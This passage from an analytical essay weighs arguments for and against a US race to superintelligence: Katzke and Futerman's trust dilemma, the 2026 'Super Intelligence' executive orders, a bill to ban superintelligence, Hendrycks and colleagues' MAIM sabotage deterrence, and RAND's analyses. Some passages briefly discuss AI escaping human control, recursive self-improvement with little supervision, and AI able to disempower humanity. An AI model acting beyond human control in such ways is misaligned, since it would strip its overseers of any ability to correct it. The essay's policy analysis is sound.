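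They write about ASI, although the Commission wrote about AGI, because they think ASI provides the clearest case for a decisive military advantage. A state might benefit from AGI by spreading it through its economy, whether or not it built AGI first. They add that several superhuman narrow systems could plausibly bring similar economic benefits. If AI transformed the world gradually, as the Industrial Revolution did, other states could probably adopt it in time to keep up militarily.

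Papers about the race rarely admit, as this one does, that AGI may be neither sufficient for a military lead nor necessary for an economic one. The admission also means that Katzke and Futerman may be answering a stronger claim than the Commission made. Substituting the stronger claim is fair if the words about the sharpest human minds are the essential part of the Commission's definition, and much less fair otherwise.

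Even ASI would give its first owner a decisive military advantage only if it advanced military capability extremely rapidly or discontinuously and undermined existing deterrents, above all a nuclear power's ability to credibly threaten retaliation. Rivals can keep pace with gradual progress, and they would also see it coming and could use force or threats to stop it. Katzke and Futerman allow that a leader could pull away slowly if nobody interfered, but they think this unlikely because gradual gains tend to spread across borders.

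So the advantage they mean is the power to neutralise a nuclear deterrent, by a disarming strike or otherwise. They write that if deterrence still works after ASI exists, ASI has not created a decisive military advantage, so battlefield superiority alone doesn't qualify. They are less careful with the people they quote. Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, has called for democracies to achieve "robust military superiority" through AI, and they treat this as the same assumption as Aschenbrenner's. But Amodei's phrase could mean only battlefield superiority.

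Katzke and Futerman assume both conditions for the sake of argument. They also assume that states put their own survival first and understand what ASI could do, and they try to show that a race under these assumptions would be self-defeating.

Katzke and Futerman's main reason is the risk of war. A nuclear power that expected to lose its deterrent would have grounds to attack the data centres and chip factories before the project was finished, perhaps with cyberattacks or conventional weapons in the hope of keeping the war limited. The United States could avoid this danger if the rival did not understand the significance of ASI, but then the rival would not be racing and there would be no reason to hurry. Secrecy could also help, but they think that energy use, supply chains and the activity of researchers would reveal a large project. The rival might also hold back because it expected to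 win, but then the race would be too close to leave any time for safety work.

Espionage doesn't help either. If the rival's spies succeed, the rival keeps pace with the project, and if they fail, it has more reason to attack. Important information leaked from the original Manhattan Project to the Soviet Union.

Under the same assumptions, an ASI that could defeat a superpower's armed forces would be extremely dangerous to its own makers if they lost control of it, and the very rapid progress that gives a decisive lead would also leave less time to develop methods of control. If the makers did keep control, the few people in charge of the system would have a decisive advantage over the rest of their own country, which would make a coup much easier. Katzke and Futerman doubt that any democratic check could restrain so much power, and do not share Aschenbrenner's trust in American constitutional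 tradition.

They conclude that the race is a trust dilemma, where each side prefers to hold back as long as it believes the other will. In their illustrative payoffs, each state gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. (Their table lists the column player's payoff first, against convention. Read in the usual order, it would make holding back the best choice whatever the other side did.) Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum started from a much more favourable view of winning, and their first payoffs ranked racing alone highest.

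The strength of this argument depends on how confident each government can be that the other will hold back. Katzke and Futerman give an example that at first counts against their argument. Suppose the United States puts the risk of losing control of its ASI at 10 percent, and thinks there is a 20 percent chance that China will build one if the United States holds back. If it considers the two outcomes equally bad, it will go ahead. It would hold back if it could reduce the 20 percent to 5, which is why they put so much weight on verification.

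They think inspectors could do the job because an ASI project would be easy to distinguish from civilian AI and separate from the rest of the economy. This looks doubtful for the United States in 2026, where the private companies that build the most capable models also sell AI to the public and use the same kinds of data centre for both.

The paper poses a problem for the Commission's recommendation whichever way AGI is defined. If AGI means a system about as good as people, being first to build it may not be decisive, and it is hard to see why the country needs a Manhattan Project. If it means a system better than the best minds at everything, being first might be decisive, but the dangers of a race would apply in full. Commissioners who hoped for something in between, such as Helberg's shift in the balance of power, would need to explain why a crash programme is the way to achieve it.

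### From "frontier" to "dominance"

The federal government's vocabulary developed separately from this debate. President Biden's National Security Memorandum of October 2024 used the word "frontier" for the most advanced models. Whether a model is at the frontier depends on the other models that exist at the time, so readers can't tell from the word alone whether a model is generally intelligent or what a government could do with it.

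Donald Trump replaced Biden in January 2025 and made "dominance" the government's central word on AI. An executive order he signed that month commits the country to maintaining and extending its "global AI dominance", for the sake of national security, a competitive economy and people's wellbeing (Federal Register, 2025). The order defines AI but not dominance, which might mean a large share of the world market for AI services, the best models or the strongest army.

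The order uses the definition of AI in *15 U.S.C. § 9401*, a machine-based system that can pursue objectives set by people and "make predictions, recommendations or decisions influencing real or virtual environments". That covers a spam filter as well as any future system more intelligent than its designers. So the policy of AI dominance is not specifically about general AI, and a government could pursue it entirely through narrow systems.

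A second order, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025), from December 2025, uses "dominance" differently. In the January order, the word referred to US dominance in AI. Here Trump states that leadership in AI will promote "dominance across many domains", which makes AI a means to dominance in other fields. In the copy of the order that the Federal Register (2025) posted before publication, he also describes the United States as racing adversaries for "supremacy" within the technological revolution.

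The December order, however, had a domestic purpose. Trump objected to a patchwork of 50 sets of state rules, including a Colorado law on algorithmic discrimination, and argued that American companies could win only if they were free of cumbersome regulation. The race with adversaries supports that argument even without an explanation of what winning would bring.

A third order, number 14409 of June 2026, again uses the phrase "global AI dominance" (Federal Register, 2026). In it, Trump links this dominance to cybersecurity and tells the committee responsible for the government's national security computer systems to make their defence a priority within 30 days. He also wants to cultivate the country's "advanced AI-enabled capabilities", a phrase that could describe either a specialised hacking tool or AGI.

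Critics nonetheless describe American policy as a race to AGI. An opinion article in The Cipher Brief, a national-security website, describes the AI Action Plan this way. Trump commissioned the plan in the January 2025 order, and the White House released it that July. The article defines AGI as the ability to replace human cognitive labour and accuses Washington of chasing superintelligence "in pursuit of permanent dominance". It attacks lock-in and superintelligence, but it is not evidence that the White House had either in mind.

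Its counterargument, which is more useful, is that AI is a continuous technology with "no single threshold that confers decisive, let alone permanent advantage", and that China is only two or three months behind in the most advanced models. If that is right, there is no leap of the kind Katzke and Futerman's argument requires. Aschenbrenner would reply that two or three months could matter enormously during an intelligence explosion. The size of the gap therefore doesn't settle the matter without an estimate of how fast the leader is advancing.

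Congress provided for a steering committee on AGI in the defence authorisation act for fiscal 2026, the yearly statute that sets policy for the armed forces.

### "Super Intelligence" as another name for AI

In September 2026 President Trump adopted "Super Intelligence", a term until then associated with Bostrom and his readers, as a label for AI. By 23 September, *'Super Intelligence'* (Croxton, 2026), an explainer on the site Defense One, had compared Trump's usage with the term's original meaning. Six days later Trump signed Executive Order 14434, "Inaugurating the Era of Super Intelligence", which tells federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" or "SI" instead of "artificial intelligence" or "AI".

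The order defines Super Intelligence as whatever the existing statute calls artificial intelligence. Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order ‘inaugurating era of Super Intelligence’* prints the definition in full. Most writers reserve the term for systems far beyond human ability, but it now officially covers every narrow AI tool the government owns, such as a spam filter or a program that picks out trucks in drone footage. Existing laws and contracts keep the old term. Mondaq's *Executive Order Rebrands AI As “Super Intelligence” And Signals Potential Federal Legislative Changes*, a legal commentary, notes that the order changes the terminology without changing which technologies federal law covers.

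The order contains no claim about military advantage. Trump writes that America is at the forefront of a technological revolution and that its most advanced systems amplify human ingenuity in science, medicine and nearly every other field. Hindustan Times explains the new label as an attempt to improve AI's public image, and cites a poll in which 71 percent of respondents wanted stricter guardrails. Trump has still taken the label seriously. On 8 October he posted that the White House regards anyone who keeps using the old term as "THE ENEMY", according to *What's In A Name?* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Arnold & Porter.

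The relabelling makes official statements harder to interpret. Before September 2026, an American promise to lead the world in superintelligence would have alarmed Chinese planners, for the reasons Katzke and Futerman give. The same promise now means only that the United States intends to lead in AI. Diplomats who have read the order will know this, but the label would hide a real change of policy, because a government that did decide to race for superintelligence in Bostrom's sense could announce it in the same words.

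On the day he signed the order, Trump also signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and Elon Musk's SpaceXAI. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as voluntary. Despite its title, the accord makes commitments about "frontier models", according to the text reproduced in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026). Each company promises internal controls, a team to check them, an outside auditor and a board committee to oversee the rest. The signatories were concerned about models that hack into systems or help with biological and chemical threats, and none of the four promises involves a lead over another country.

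Trump returned to the language of competition on 4 October, when he announced a Super Intelligence Force under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. Gulf News' *Trump unveils ‘Super Intelligence Force’ as US races ahead in AI* quotes its task as ensuring that America "continues to lead the World in Super Intelligence". Trump added that many people consider the technology bigger than the Industrial Revolution and the internet. The comparison suggests economic change on a huge scale, but it is hard to tell from it whether he expects any military advantage.

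"The risk of not being first is high," Clayton told The Wall Street Journal, in an interview that STL.News' *Trump Creates 'Super Intelligence Force' for AI Policy* (2026) cites via Reuters. A country can keep leading for as long as a technology develops, but being first requires a specific goal. Super Intelligence, defined as AI of any kind, can't be that goal because computers have met the statutory definition for decades. Clayton presumably had some more advanced capability in mind. His group has 120 days, until about the beginning of February 2027, to report on risks, opportunities and the proper role of government. By December, Frances Townsend, who advised President George W. Bush on homeland security, was arguing in RealClearPolitics' *White House's New SI Force Should Be Used To Win* (2026) that the group had a chance to strengthen national security.

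### A rival definition in Congress

Opponents of superintelligence have also had to define it, because they want to make building it a crime. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a summary of the bill that Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September 2026, defines it as any AI whose capabilities "match or exceed" human ones across a broad range of domains or tasks. Most people would call that AGI, whereas the Commission used "AGI" for something close to superintelligence. *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*, a report on the same legislation in Hong Kong's *The Standard*, gives the test as surpassing people in most fields, which is much harder to meet.

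The bill also counts an AI as superintelligence if it could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity, including by overthrowing the US government. This test does not depend on generality, so the ban would cover a system that could bring down a government by hacking alone, even if it could not write a competent essay. Because the test includes the dangerous capability, any system that meets it would be militarily important by definition.

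Neither chamber has passed the bill. As of November 2026, the House version was with the Committee on Oversight and Government Reform and the Senate version with the Committee on Commerce, Science, and Transportation.

The government's definition may also change. Trump's September order gave his science adviser 60 days, until 28 November, to propose a statutory definition of Super Intelligence that reflects the abilities of today's most advanced systems. According to the order, those systems do "much more than imitate or automate discrete aspects of human intelligence". If the drafters used that phrase as their test, the definition would probably exclude narrow tools, and federal law would for the first time separate them from general AI. If they instead relied on the order's praise for systems that amplify human ingenuity, the definition could still cover almost any software.

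The order does not require the science adviser to publish the proposal, according to Arnold & Porter, and only Congress can change the statute. Democrats won majorities there in the November elections. In *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), Crowell & Moring, another law firm, expects the division between Congress and the White House to leave the scope and timing of any AI law uncertain.

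## "Superintelligence Strategy" (2025): dominance with and without nuclear deterrence

"Superintelligence Strategy" (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) appeared less than four months after the Commission asked Congress for a Manhattan Project. It warned that a state which made such a bid for dominance should expect its rivals to sabotage the effort. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a research organisation. Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang then headed Scale AI, which supplied training data to AI laboratories. The paper uses "superintelligence" in its usual sense.

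"Superintelligence Strategy" sorts the military advantages of superintelligence by whether the enemy's nuclear deterrent survives, which Aschenbrenner does not do. "Subnuclear dominance" would let a state project power widely and subdue its adversaries while nuclear deterrence held. A "strategic monopoly" on power would overturn nuclear deterrence and let one state do as it liked with all the others. Strategic monopoly is close to Bostrom's decisive strategic advantage, and Katzke and Futerman had the same condition in mind. Subnuclear dominance combines battlefield superiority with considerable coercive leverage.

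It is hard to say how much leverage subnuclear dominance would give a state over Russia, because that state would have to stop short of whatever Russia would use nuclear weapons to prevent. Hendrycks himself later gave an example that makes this limit look quite low. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) point out that American generals have indicated they would answer a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure with nuclear force. They use the example to show that a vague threat can still deter, but a cyberweapon that suddenly destroys a country's infrastructure is also one of the main examples of a subnuclear weapon in "Superintelligence Strategy". If the generals mean what they say, its owner could use it freely only against countries that have no nuclear weapons and no nuclear-armed ally.

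### Six weapons and what they need

Hendrycks and colleagues give three examples for each kind of dominance.

| Weapon | Kind of dominance | What AI might contribute |
|---|---|---|
| Cyberweapon against critical infrastructure | Subnuclear | Finding and exploiting flaws in many networks at once |
| Electromagnetic-pulse devices, which burn out electronics | Subnuclear | Help with the design |
| Next-generation drones | Subnuclear | Flying, choosing targets and coordinating without operators |
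| A "transparent ocean" in which submarines cannot hide | Strategic monopoly | Better sensors, or better analysis of what they record |
| Tracking of mobile nuclear launchers | Strategic monopoly | Following vehicles through satellite and radar data |
| Missile defence | Strategic monopoly | Telling warheads from decoys and guiding interceptors |

The same weapon can undermine nuclear deterrence or leave it intact, depending on its target. A cyberweapon might damage only infrastructure, or it might cut the links between a president and his missile crews. Aschenbrenner's mouse-sized drones were meant to disarm a nuclear power. Hendrycks and Khoja list missile defences, drones and cyberweapons as "superweapons" without sorting them this way.

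None of the six clearly needs superintelligence individually. Drones are the easiest case, since armies already fly them with specialised software, and Hendrycks and colleagues treat them elsewhere in the paper as conventional weapons. An electromagnetic-pulse device need not contain any AI. Tracking launchers and telling warheads from decoys are pattern-recognition problems, which narrow systems have handled well in other fields. Missile defence also needs huge numbers of interceptors, and Hendrycks and colleagues accept that industrial capacity limits it. A cyberweapon is probably the hardest of the three subnuclear weapons, because the attacker must understand many unfamiliar systems, but a program could be excellent at hacking without being able to do other things, such as biology.

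"Superintelligence Strategy" does not make general intelligence the threshold for danger. In answer to a question about AGI, it sets the term aside as too vague and names three capabilities it considers more important: sophisticated cyberattacks, expert-level virology and fully autonomous AI research. An AI could have any one of these without the others.

The case that superintelligence is necessary is stronger for strategic monopoly than for subnuclear dominance. The large nuclear powers spread their weapons among submarines, silos, trucks and aircraft, so finding every submarine would still leave the trucks. An attacker would need several breakthroughs, all ready before the rival could react to the first. Hendrycks and Khoja therefore think that the ability to develop and field new breakthroughs faster than everyone else matters more than any particular superweapon. A broad AI research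 force could work on all the problems together. A government could also run four narrow programmes side by side, but each would have to succeed, and at roughly the same time. Superintelligence is therefore the likelier route to a monopoly, though the narrow programmes remain a possible one.

### Ten thousand copies of one researcher

The route Hendrycks and colleagues describe starts with AI that does AI research. They use "intelligence recursion" to mean AI systems carrying out the research and development entirely by themselves, rather than helping human researchers. (Whether an AI that can do this is already general is a separate dispute.) In their example, one AI does world-class AI research at 100 times human pace and is copied 10,000 times, which gives the working time of a million researchers.

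"Superintelligence Strategy" doesn't assume that progress would speed up anywhere near a millionfold, but it points out that even a tenfold speed-up overall would fit a decade of AI development into a year. The gap between those figures leaves plenty of room for delays, such as when the artificial researchers wait for computers to run their experiments. Aschenbrenner expected the same compression from a much larger workforce.

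If each generation of AI built a better one fast enough, and the gains did not soon level off, this recursion could become an intelligence explosion. Hendrycks and colleagues take this possibility very seriously, but they accept that a state could gain a large lead without one. Suppose two states are level, and one starts a recursion six months before the other. At ten times the old speed, it makes five years of progress in those six months, while its rival makes six months' worth. The rival then starts its own recursion four and a half years behind, measured at the old speed.

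This partly answers an objection by the forecaster Peter Wildeford and his colleague Oscar Delaney, who doubt that either country could gain a decisive lead when American and Chinese AI are probably only months apart. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that a country with a small lead could leap ahead to superintelligence if it automated its research first.

But the four and a half years would be a lead in AI, and the state would still have to turn that lead into weapons, the step where Shulman's 2011 argument was weakest. So a tenfold speed-up without an intelligence explosion seems more likely to produce subnuclear dominance, through software that a state can use immediately for hacking and drones. Strategic monopoly requires either a much larger jump in intelligence or a lead that lasts until factories have caught up.

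Hendrycks and Khoja also consider a recursion a plausible way to lose control of superintelligence, because people would supervise very little of the work as one AI designed the next. They expect a recursion to alarm even a country's allies.

### Sabotage, and what should provoke it

Hendrycks and colleagues expect rival states to disable such a project before its outcome is known, because either outcome would put their survival at stake. If the leader kept control of a vastly superior AI, it could dominate them, and if it lost control, the AI might threaten everyone. Rivals' methods range from covertly spoiling a training run to physically attacking data centres. A state that foresaw this would not attempt a monopoly. The paper calls this arrangement Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after mutual assured destruction.

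Katzke and Futerman concluded more simply from the same danger of attack that states should not race. Hendrycks and colleagues want governments to manage that danger through an agreed ladder of escalation, talks about which activities are unacceptable, and inspections. *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, published by the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, separates the prediction that the United States will not build superintelligence alone, because China would threaten or carry out sabotage, from the recommendation that the two countries advance slowly and together under that threat. A reader can accept either claim and reject the other.

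The threat is aimed at destabilising projects, above all bids for monopoly, and Hendrycks and colleagues want states to spare data centres that only run ordinary AI services. A rival must therefore judge what a project is for. This is hard because subnuclear dominance and strategic monopoly differ in what the finished weapons can do, while spies see chips, power lines and researchers. The same computer cluster could help design better drones or a sensor that finds submarines, and its owners may not have decided which.

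Hendrycks and Khoja get round this by tying the threat to an activity. If a huge fleet of AIs is engineering the next generation of AI with no human involvement, they think disruption is clearly warranted, whatever the owners intend. Inspectors might be able to observe that activity. But the test would also catch a company that automated its research to sell a better product, and it would miss a state that sought a monopoly with narrow AI. A navy that trained a specialised program to detect submarines would not be using AI to build better AI, and it might need so little computing power that no rival noticed. MAIM protects nuclear deterrence only if overturning it requires superintelligence, or at least automated AI research.

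The authors describe the target differently in three places, so a Chinese official trying to work out which projects were safe would get three different answers. In the paper's summary, states threaten to sabotage "destabilizing" AI projects. In the version of the summary in *On the Rationality of Deterring ASI*, they may sabotage "competing" ones, which could mean almost any ambitious foreign laboratory. The authors' TIME opinion article, *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI*, calls for the United States to promise retaliation against any destabilising project, "especially those aiming for superintelligence", which implies that other projects would qualify too.

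Officials on the same side may not agree either. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes exercises at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, in which participants had to recommend a US response to the development of an AGI. Their advice depended on how much time they thought the government had, which depended on how they defined AGI. Those who believed AGI gave a first-mover advantage wanted a more aggressive response, even though it would mean bypassing the government's normal procedures.

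By September 2026, Jacob Stokes of the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), an American think tank, was discussing such attacks as options for Washington if China were about to reach AGI first. TechRadar's *Bomb Chinese data centers to prevent development of AGI* quotes his options, which range from infiltration and cyberattack to "destroying things with missiles and bombs", the one he considers most dangerous. Hendrycks and Khoja had already dismissed "AGI" as too vacuous a threshold to usefully shape a rival's expectations. Stokes seems to see part of the problem, since he wants the government to start assessing what intelligence it would need to justify each step, according to Azernews' *Former Obama-era official urges US to prepare extreme measures*.

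### Can the threat work?

RAND researchers Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr criticised the plan in the month it came out. In *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* (2025), they doubted both that the threat was credible and that it would deter anyone. Mazarr restated the case in a later essay, *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, arguing that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. He also doubts that either would know enough about the other's progress to justify starting a war, since there is no obvious threshold for attacking. Each side would be close to paranoid about the other, and a mistake could set off a conflict.

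Hendrycks and Khoja answer that saboteurs have easier options. The most advanced AI needs data centres so large and hot that a state can't readily put them underground. Most laboratories have lax security, and powerful states could delay supplies of the best chips for months or years. Protecting all of this would divert time and money from the race.

The two sides are partly talking about different operations. A saboteur may need to reach only one site or one employee to delay a single training run, so Mazarr's figure of hundreds of targets doesn't apply. Permanently keeping a superpower from building superintelligence would require repeated sabotage, while the victim learned to disperse and guard its computers. Hendrycks and Khoja accept something like this, because they hope only to delay a dangerous project for some years, until states can agree on a more stable and verifiable arrangement.

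Data centres have already been physically attacked. According to the newsletter X-Risk Daily's *Iran Strikes AWS Data Centres, Establishing Cloud Infrastructure as Legitimate Military Target* (2026), Iranian drones struck two Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates on 1 March 2026, and a third commercial site in Bahrain was also hit. These were commercial buildings close to Iran, whereas RAND worries about an attack on American or Chinese soil.

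Rehman and colleagues had a further objection, which doesn't depend on how well states can attack each other's AI programmes. A state loses its programme whether it obeys the threat or defies it and suffers an attack. Suppose a government thinks sabotage has a 60 percent chance of stopping it. If it races, it has a 40 percent chance of getting what it wants, and if it holds back, it has none. Unless an attack would make it lose more than the programme, it should race.

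Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM would be useful even against a state determined to race. Threats tied to recursion would push it towards less risky methods, and it would have to spend resources on protection. If it hardened its sites and ignored every warning, other states would know its intentions and could consider "sober next steps". This is a reasonable answer, but those unnamed steps would have to impose the extra penalty that Rehman and colleagues find missing. They would presumably be threats against something other than AI, like those that nuclear powers already make to each other and are reluctant to carry out. Hendrycks and Khoja also say they don't believe a state that foresaw such a response would continue whatever the consequences, but that is the point in dispute.

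The two sides also disagree about who the aggressor is. Rehman and colleagues call the threat of sabotage unilateral and coercive, while Hendrycks and Khoja say those words describe the pursuit of total dominance, and that the saboteur acts in self-defence. They expect international norms to shift toward this view as governments grasp the stakes. China's reaction to Stokes showed little sign of this. *Military strikes on China's data centers?*, a commentary in the state-run Global Times, calls talk of using force against civilian infrastructure "indistinguishable from terrorism" and warns that the global digital order would collapse if any country's supercomputers could be labelled a strategic threat. This is only one commentary, and it was responding to a more one-sided proposal, in which the United States does the bombing. But a threat that the threatened country regards as terrorism could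 easily provoke the war it is meant to prevent.

Mazarr thinks the analogy with mutual assured destruction is backwards. The Cold War was stable because neither side could gain from striking first, whereas MAIM makes striking first the normal way to keep order. He wants the United States and China to promise not to attack each other's AI, and would rely on better intelligence, continued investment in AI, and stronger defences across society against cyberattacks and other harm. Hendrycks and Khoja agree that the two systems differ. They think MAIM should be judged as pre-emption, and compare it to American action against Iran's nuclear programme. That comparison makes MAIM easier to understand but less reassuring, because Iran has no nuclear weapons to retaliate with.

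### Is the monopoly credible?

Sabotage makes sense only if a rival could gain a monopoly. Mazarr thinks superintelligence will emerge from "a thousand incremental steps", unevenly across fields, and that many of its benefits will take years to appear because people must validate discoveries and manufacture products. On this view, no single moment would let one country impose its will on the rest. He also complains that Hendrycks and colleagues don't explain precisely how their superweapons would upset the balance of power. More bluntly, the political scientist Erica Lonergan (2025), in *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence*, offers their argument as a leading example of hype about AI and nuclear stability.

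IAPS argues more specifically that even a very capable AI would be unlikely to disable a whole nuclear arsenal, and that dozens of warheads could survive. Wildeford, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, adds that rivals would respond, and could harden their nuclear forces or steal the leader's models.

The possibility of theft complicates the argument for MAIM, because Hendrycks and Khoja cite the laboratories' poor security as a reason sabotage would succeed. A spy who can get in to sabotage a model can probably also copy it, and then the leader is no longer the only one who has it. Hendrycks and Khoja could answer that a stolen model is less useful to a country with fewer chips, since one with a tenth of the leader's chips could run only about a tenth as many artificial researchers.

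The argument also depends on how fast a recursion would go. David Abecassis, another critic, suggests that it might take only days or weeks, too little time for rivals to respond. Hendrycks and Khoja say that most projections put it at months to years, which leaves "plenty of time to disrupt". But a slower recursion also gives rivals more time to copy the leader, start recursions of their own or move their missiles. MAIM works only if a recursion is fast enough to give one state a monopoly and slow enough for the others to notice and stop it. A recursion could fall within that range of speeds, though nobody has much evidence about how wide the range is. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* argues that noticing would be harder than MAIM assumes, which narrows the range further. Hendrycks and Khoja see this as a problem with any race to superintelligence,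 and think inspections would ease it.

The strongest reply in *Superintelligence Strategy* to doubts about credibility is that leading AI companies plan to automate their research, and states can't base their security on the hope that those companies are wrong. Even a small chance of a strategic monopoly might frighten a government into sabotage, whether or not the monopoly would ever have come about. Mazarr accepts that perceptions matter as much as reality, but he thinks neither Washington nor Beijing currently expects a sudden and decisive shift. He adds that Chinese experts see a gradual contest in which applying AI matters as much as having the best model. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), also at RAND, see danger in the belief itself. Their paper, *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, blames the expectation of an overwhelming and lasting first-mover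 advantage for driving an all-out race.

Mazarr's case for gradual change is much weaker against subnuclear dominance. A country could improve its drones and cyberweapons over ten years without ever making a rival feel obliged to attack, and end up able to win any war that stayed below the nuclear threshold. Mazarr does want the United States to avoid falling decisively behind. MAIM would be little help to a country that had fallen behind in this way, because MAIM's threats are aimed at sudden bids for monopoly.

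## RAND and CNAS: a sudden weapon or a gradual shift in power

In *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems* (Mitre, 2025), Mazarr's colleague Jim Mitre, who then directed RAND's work on global and emerging risks, had already discussed both a sudden breakthrough and a gradual shift in power. He presented them to a subcommittee of the Senate Armed Services Committee in March 2025, a month after writing up the five problems with Joel Predd, a senior engineer at RAND.

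He told the senators that AGI might suddenly produce a "wonder weapon" that gives its first owner a large advantage. It might also shift power between states as their armed forces adopt it. It might help people without expertise build dangerous weapons, or act on its own, beyond human control. The race to build it might also cause a war.

Only the wonder weapon and the systemic shift could give one state an advantage over another. A model that teaches an amateur to write malware can harm the country that built it as much as any other. Mitre defines AGI as "human-level or superhuman-level intelligence across a wide variety of cognitive tasks", which is broad enough to include both Aschenbrenner's remote worker and his superintelligence.

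### A first strike in cyberspace

Mitre's example of a wonder weapon is an AI so good at finding and exploiting weaknesses in enemy cyberdefences that it allows "a splendid first cyber strike". The strike he describes "completely disables a retaliatory cyberstrike", but the victim would still have its missiles, submarines and bombers unless the attack also reached the systems that control them, which Mitre doesn't suggest. A listener could easily have thought he meant a disarming strike, because nuclear strategists use "splendid first strike" for an attack that destroys the enemy's entire arsenal.

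The risk of nuclear retaliation, which limits the use of Hendrycks and colleagues' cyberweapon, would therefore limit this one too.

Mitre is fairly cautious about the effects. He says the weapon could disrupt the military balance "in key theaters", help dangerous capabilities spread and speed up the race. A changed balance in one region is battlefield superiority. If China blinded Taiwan's radars and jammed its logistics for a week, it might be able to land an army, which could decide the war. Mitre calls the weapon "decisive" without limiting the claim to one region.

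Mitre also asks what the government would do if a laboratory announced a model that could supply the equivalent of a million programmers, each as capable as the top 1 percent of human ones. Such a model might not be AGI by his own definition, since it could meet this description without being able to run a hospital or negotiate a treaty. Its advantage would come mainly from numbers, because a million good programmers could search all of an enemy's software for flaws at once. Mitre may have chosen this example because he was speaking to a subcommittee on cybersecurity, but it doesn't show that the wonder weapon needs general AI.

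The advantage might not last either. Richard Danzig, a former Secretary of the Navy who sits on RAND's board, calls the first-mover advantage in cyberspace "significant but perishable" in ChinaTalk's *Richard Danzig on AI and Cyber*. The state that moves first can repair its own software before anyone attacks it. It can also hide attack code in an opponent's systems and deter the opponent by threatening to use it. Both benefits shrink once the opponent has similar tools and can find the hidden code.

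RAND researchers soon used the term "wonder weapons" more broadly. RAND's *Incentives for U.S.-China Conflict, Competition, and Cooperation* (2025) describes them as "capable of overwhelming intelligence systems, information ecosystems, and cyber defenses". Overwhelming an information ecosystem presumably means flooding a country with propaganda, which might weaken a government but would not disarm it.

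### Adoption and the systemic shift

Mitre bases his argument for a systemic shift on the history of military innovation. He cites the political scientist Michael Horowitz's finding, in *The Diffusion of Military Power* (2010), that the ability to adopt a new technology matters more than achieving the breakthrough first. If American, allied and rival armed forces all gain access to AGI, the advantage will go to whichever reorganises best.

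Mitre names three contests that AGI could upset: hiders against finders, precision against mass (a few accurate weapons against many cheap ones), and centralised against decentralised command.

The contest between hiders and finders includes missile submarines and the navies that hunt them. If finders gained steadily for ten years, they could undermine nuclear deterrence as thoroughly as a sudden invention would. Hendrycks and colleagues placed the transparent ocean under strategic monopoly, their most extreme kind of dominance. A gradual shift can therefore end in a very large advantage. The main difference from a sudden invention is that a rival would have years of warning to build quieter submarines or put more warheads on trucks.

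Weisiger (2025), in *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence*, also thinks AGI would probably give the first country to develop it modest military advantages, which people can easily overstate. According to Perry World House's *The Path of Most Resistance*, strategic surprise depends on armed forces integrating AGI into their capabilities, and AGI's sharpest effect on international security would be in information.

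The historical argument is weaker for AGI than for tanks or aircraft carriers, because no earlier technology could help with its own adoption. An AGI that did the work of engineers and staff officers could rewrite an army's software, draft its new doctrine and train its recruits. The AGI could not make generals trust it, and someone would still have to build the equipment. But the gap between invention and use might be much shorter than those Horowitz studied.

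A government that expected a wonder weapon would concentrate on building the best model and guarding it from spies. One that expected a systemic shift would spend more on training, procurement and experiments with new kinds of military unit. In RAND's *Artificial General Intelligence and National Security* (2025), Mitre doesn't choose between them, saying any sensible strategy should consider all five problems and "not over-optimize for any one". A Manhattan Project makes sense if only the lead matters, but it might push China to race harder. A moratorium might keep a dangerous AI from escaping, but a rival could use the pause to get ahead.

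RAND researchers have since described the competition as a "pentathlon" of five races: to develop AGI, to turn AI into military power, to adopt it across the economy, to dominate the global AI ecosystem and to manage its largest risks. In this view, a country could lose the race to AGI and still come out ahead overall, which would be impossible if AGI gave the winner a decisive strategic advantage in Bostrom's sense.

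### Five essays and an unspecified prize

RAND and Perry World House, a research centre at the University of Pennsylvania, commissioned five essays on what a race to AGI would do to international stability. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025) disagree about where the danger lies, and much of their disagreement is about nuclear weapons.

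James Fearon, a political scientist, argues that AGI will neither make a splendid first strike reliable against a well-prepared nuclear power nor provide a perfect defence against nuclear attack. Both tasks are extremely complex, and nobody can test either under real conditions. The defender also has many ways to respond, such as decoys, random movements, computers kept off every network and other means of delivering its warheads. Fearon concludes that even if AGI gave a state a massive economic and conventional military lead, that state still could not safely invade a nuclear-armed peer.

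His point about testing is probably his best, because greater intelligence does not obviously remove the problem. An attacker could simulate the strike millions of times, but the simulation would include only the warheads the attacker knew about. His argument is much less reassuring for a country with a small or badly hidden arsenal, so AGI might let the United States disarm North Korea but not Russia.

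Sarah Kreps thinks the most dangerous time is the uncertain period before AGI arrives, when governments can easily misjudge each other's progress and intentions. She suggests that a faster and more transparent race might therefore be safer. Her argument depends on Fearon being roughly right. If AGI made a disarming strike possible, a government that could see a rival's progress clearly would mainly learn how little time it had left to attack.

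Miles Brundage takes the opposite view on speed. He expects competition to make companies and countries neglect safety, and he warns that a state that believes its deterrent is about to fail may feel an "imperative to strike first". Karl Mueller of RAND similarly argues that a government that feared being disarmed by AGI might attack to prevent it, even if AGI could never disarm a nuclear power.

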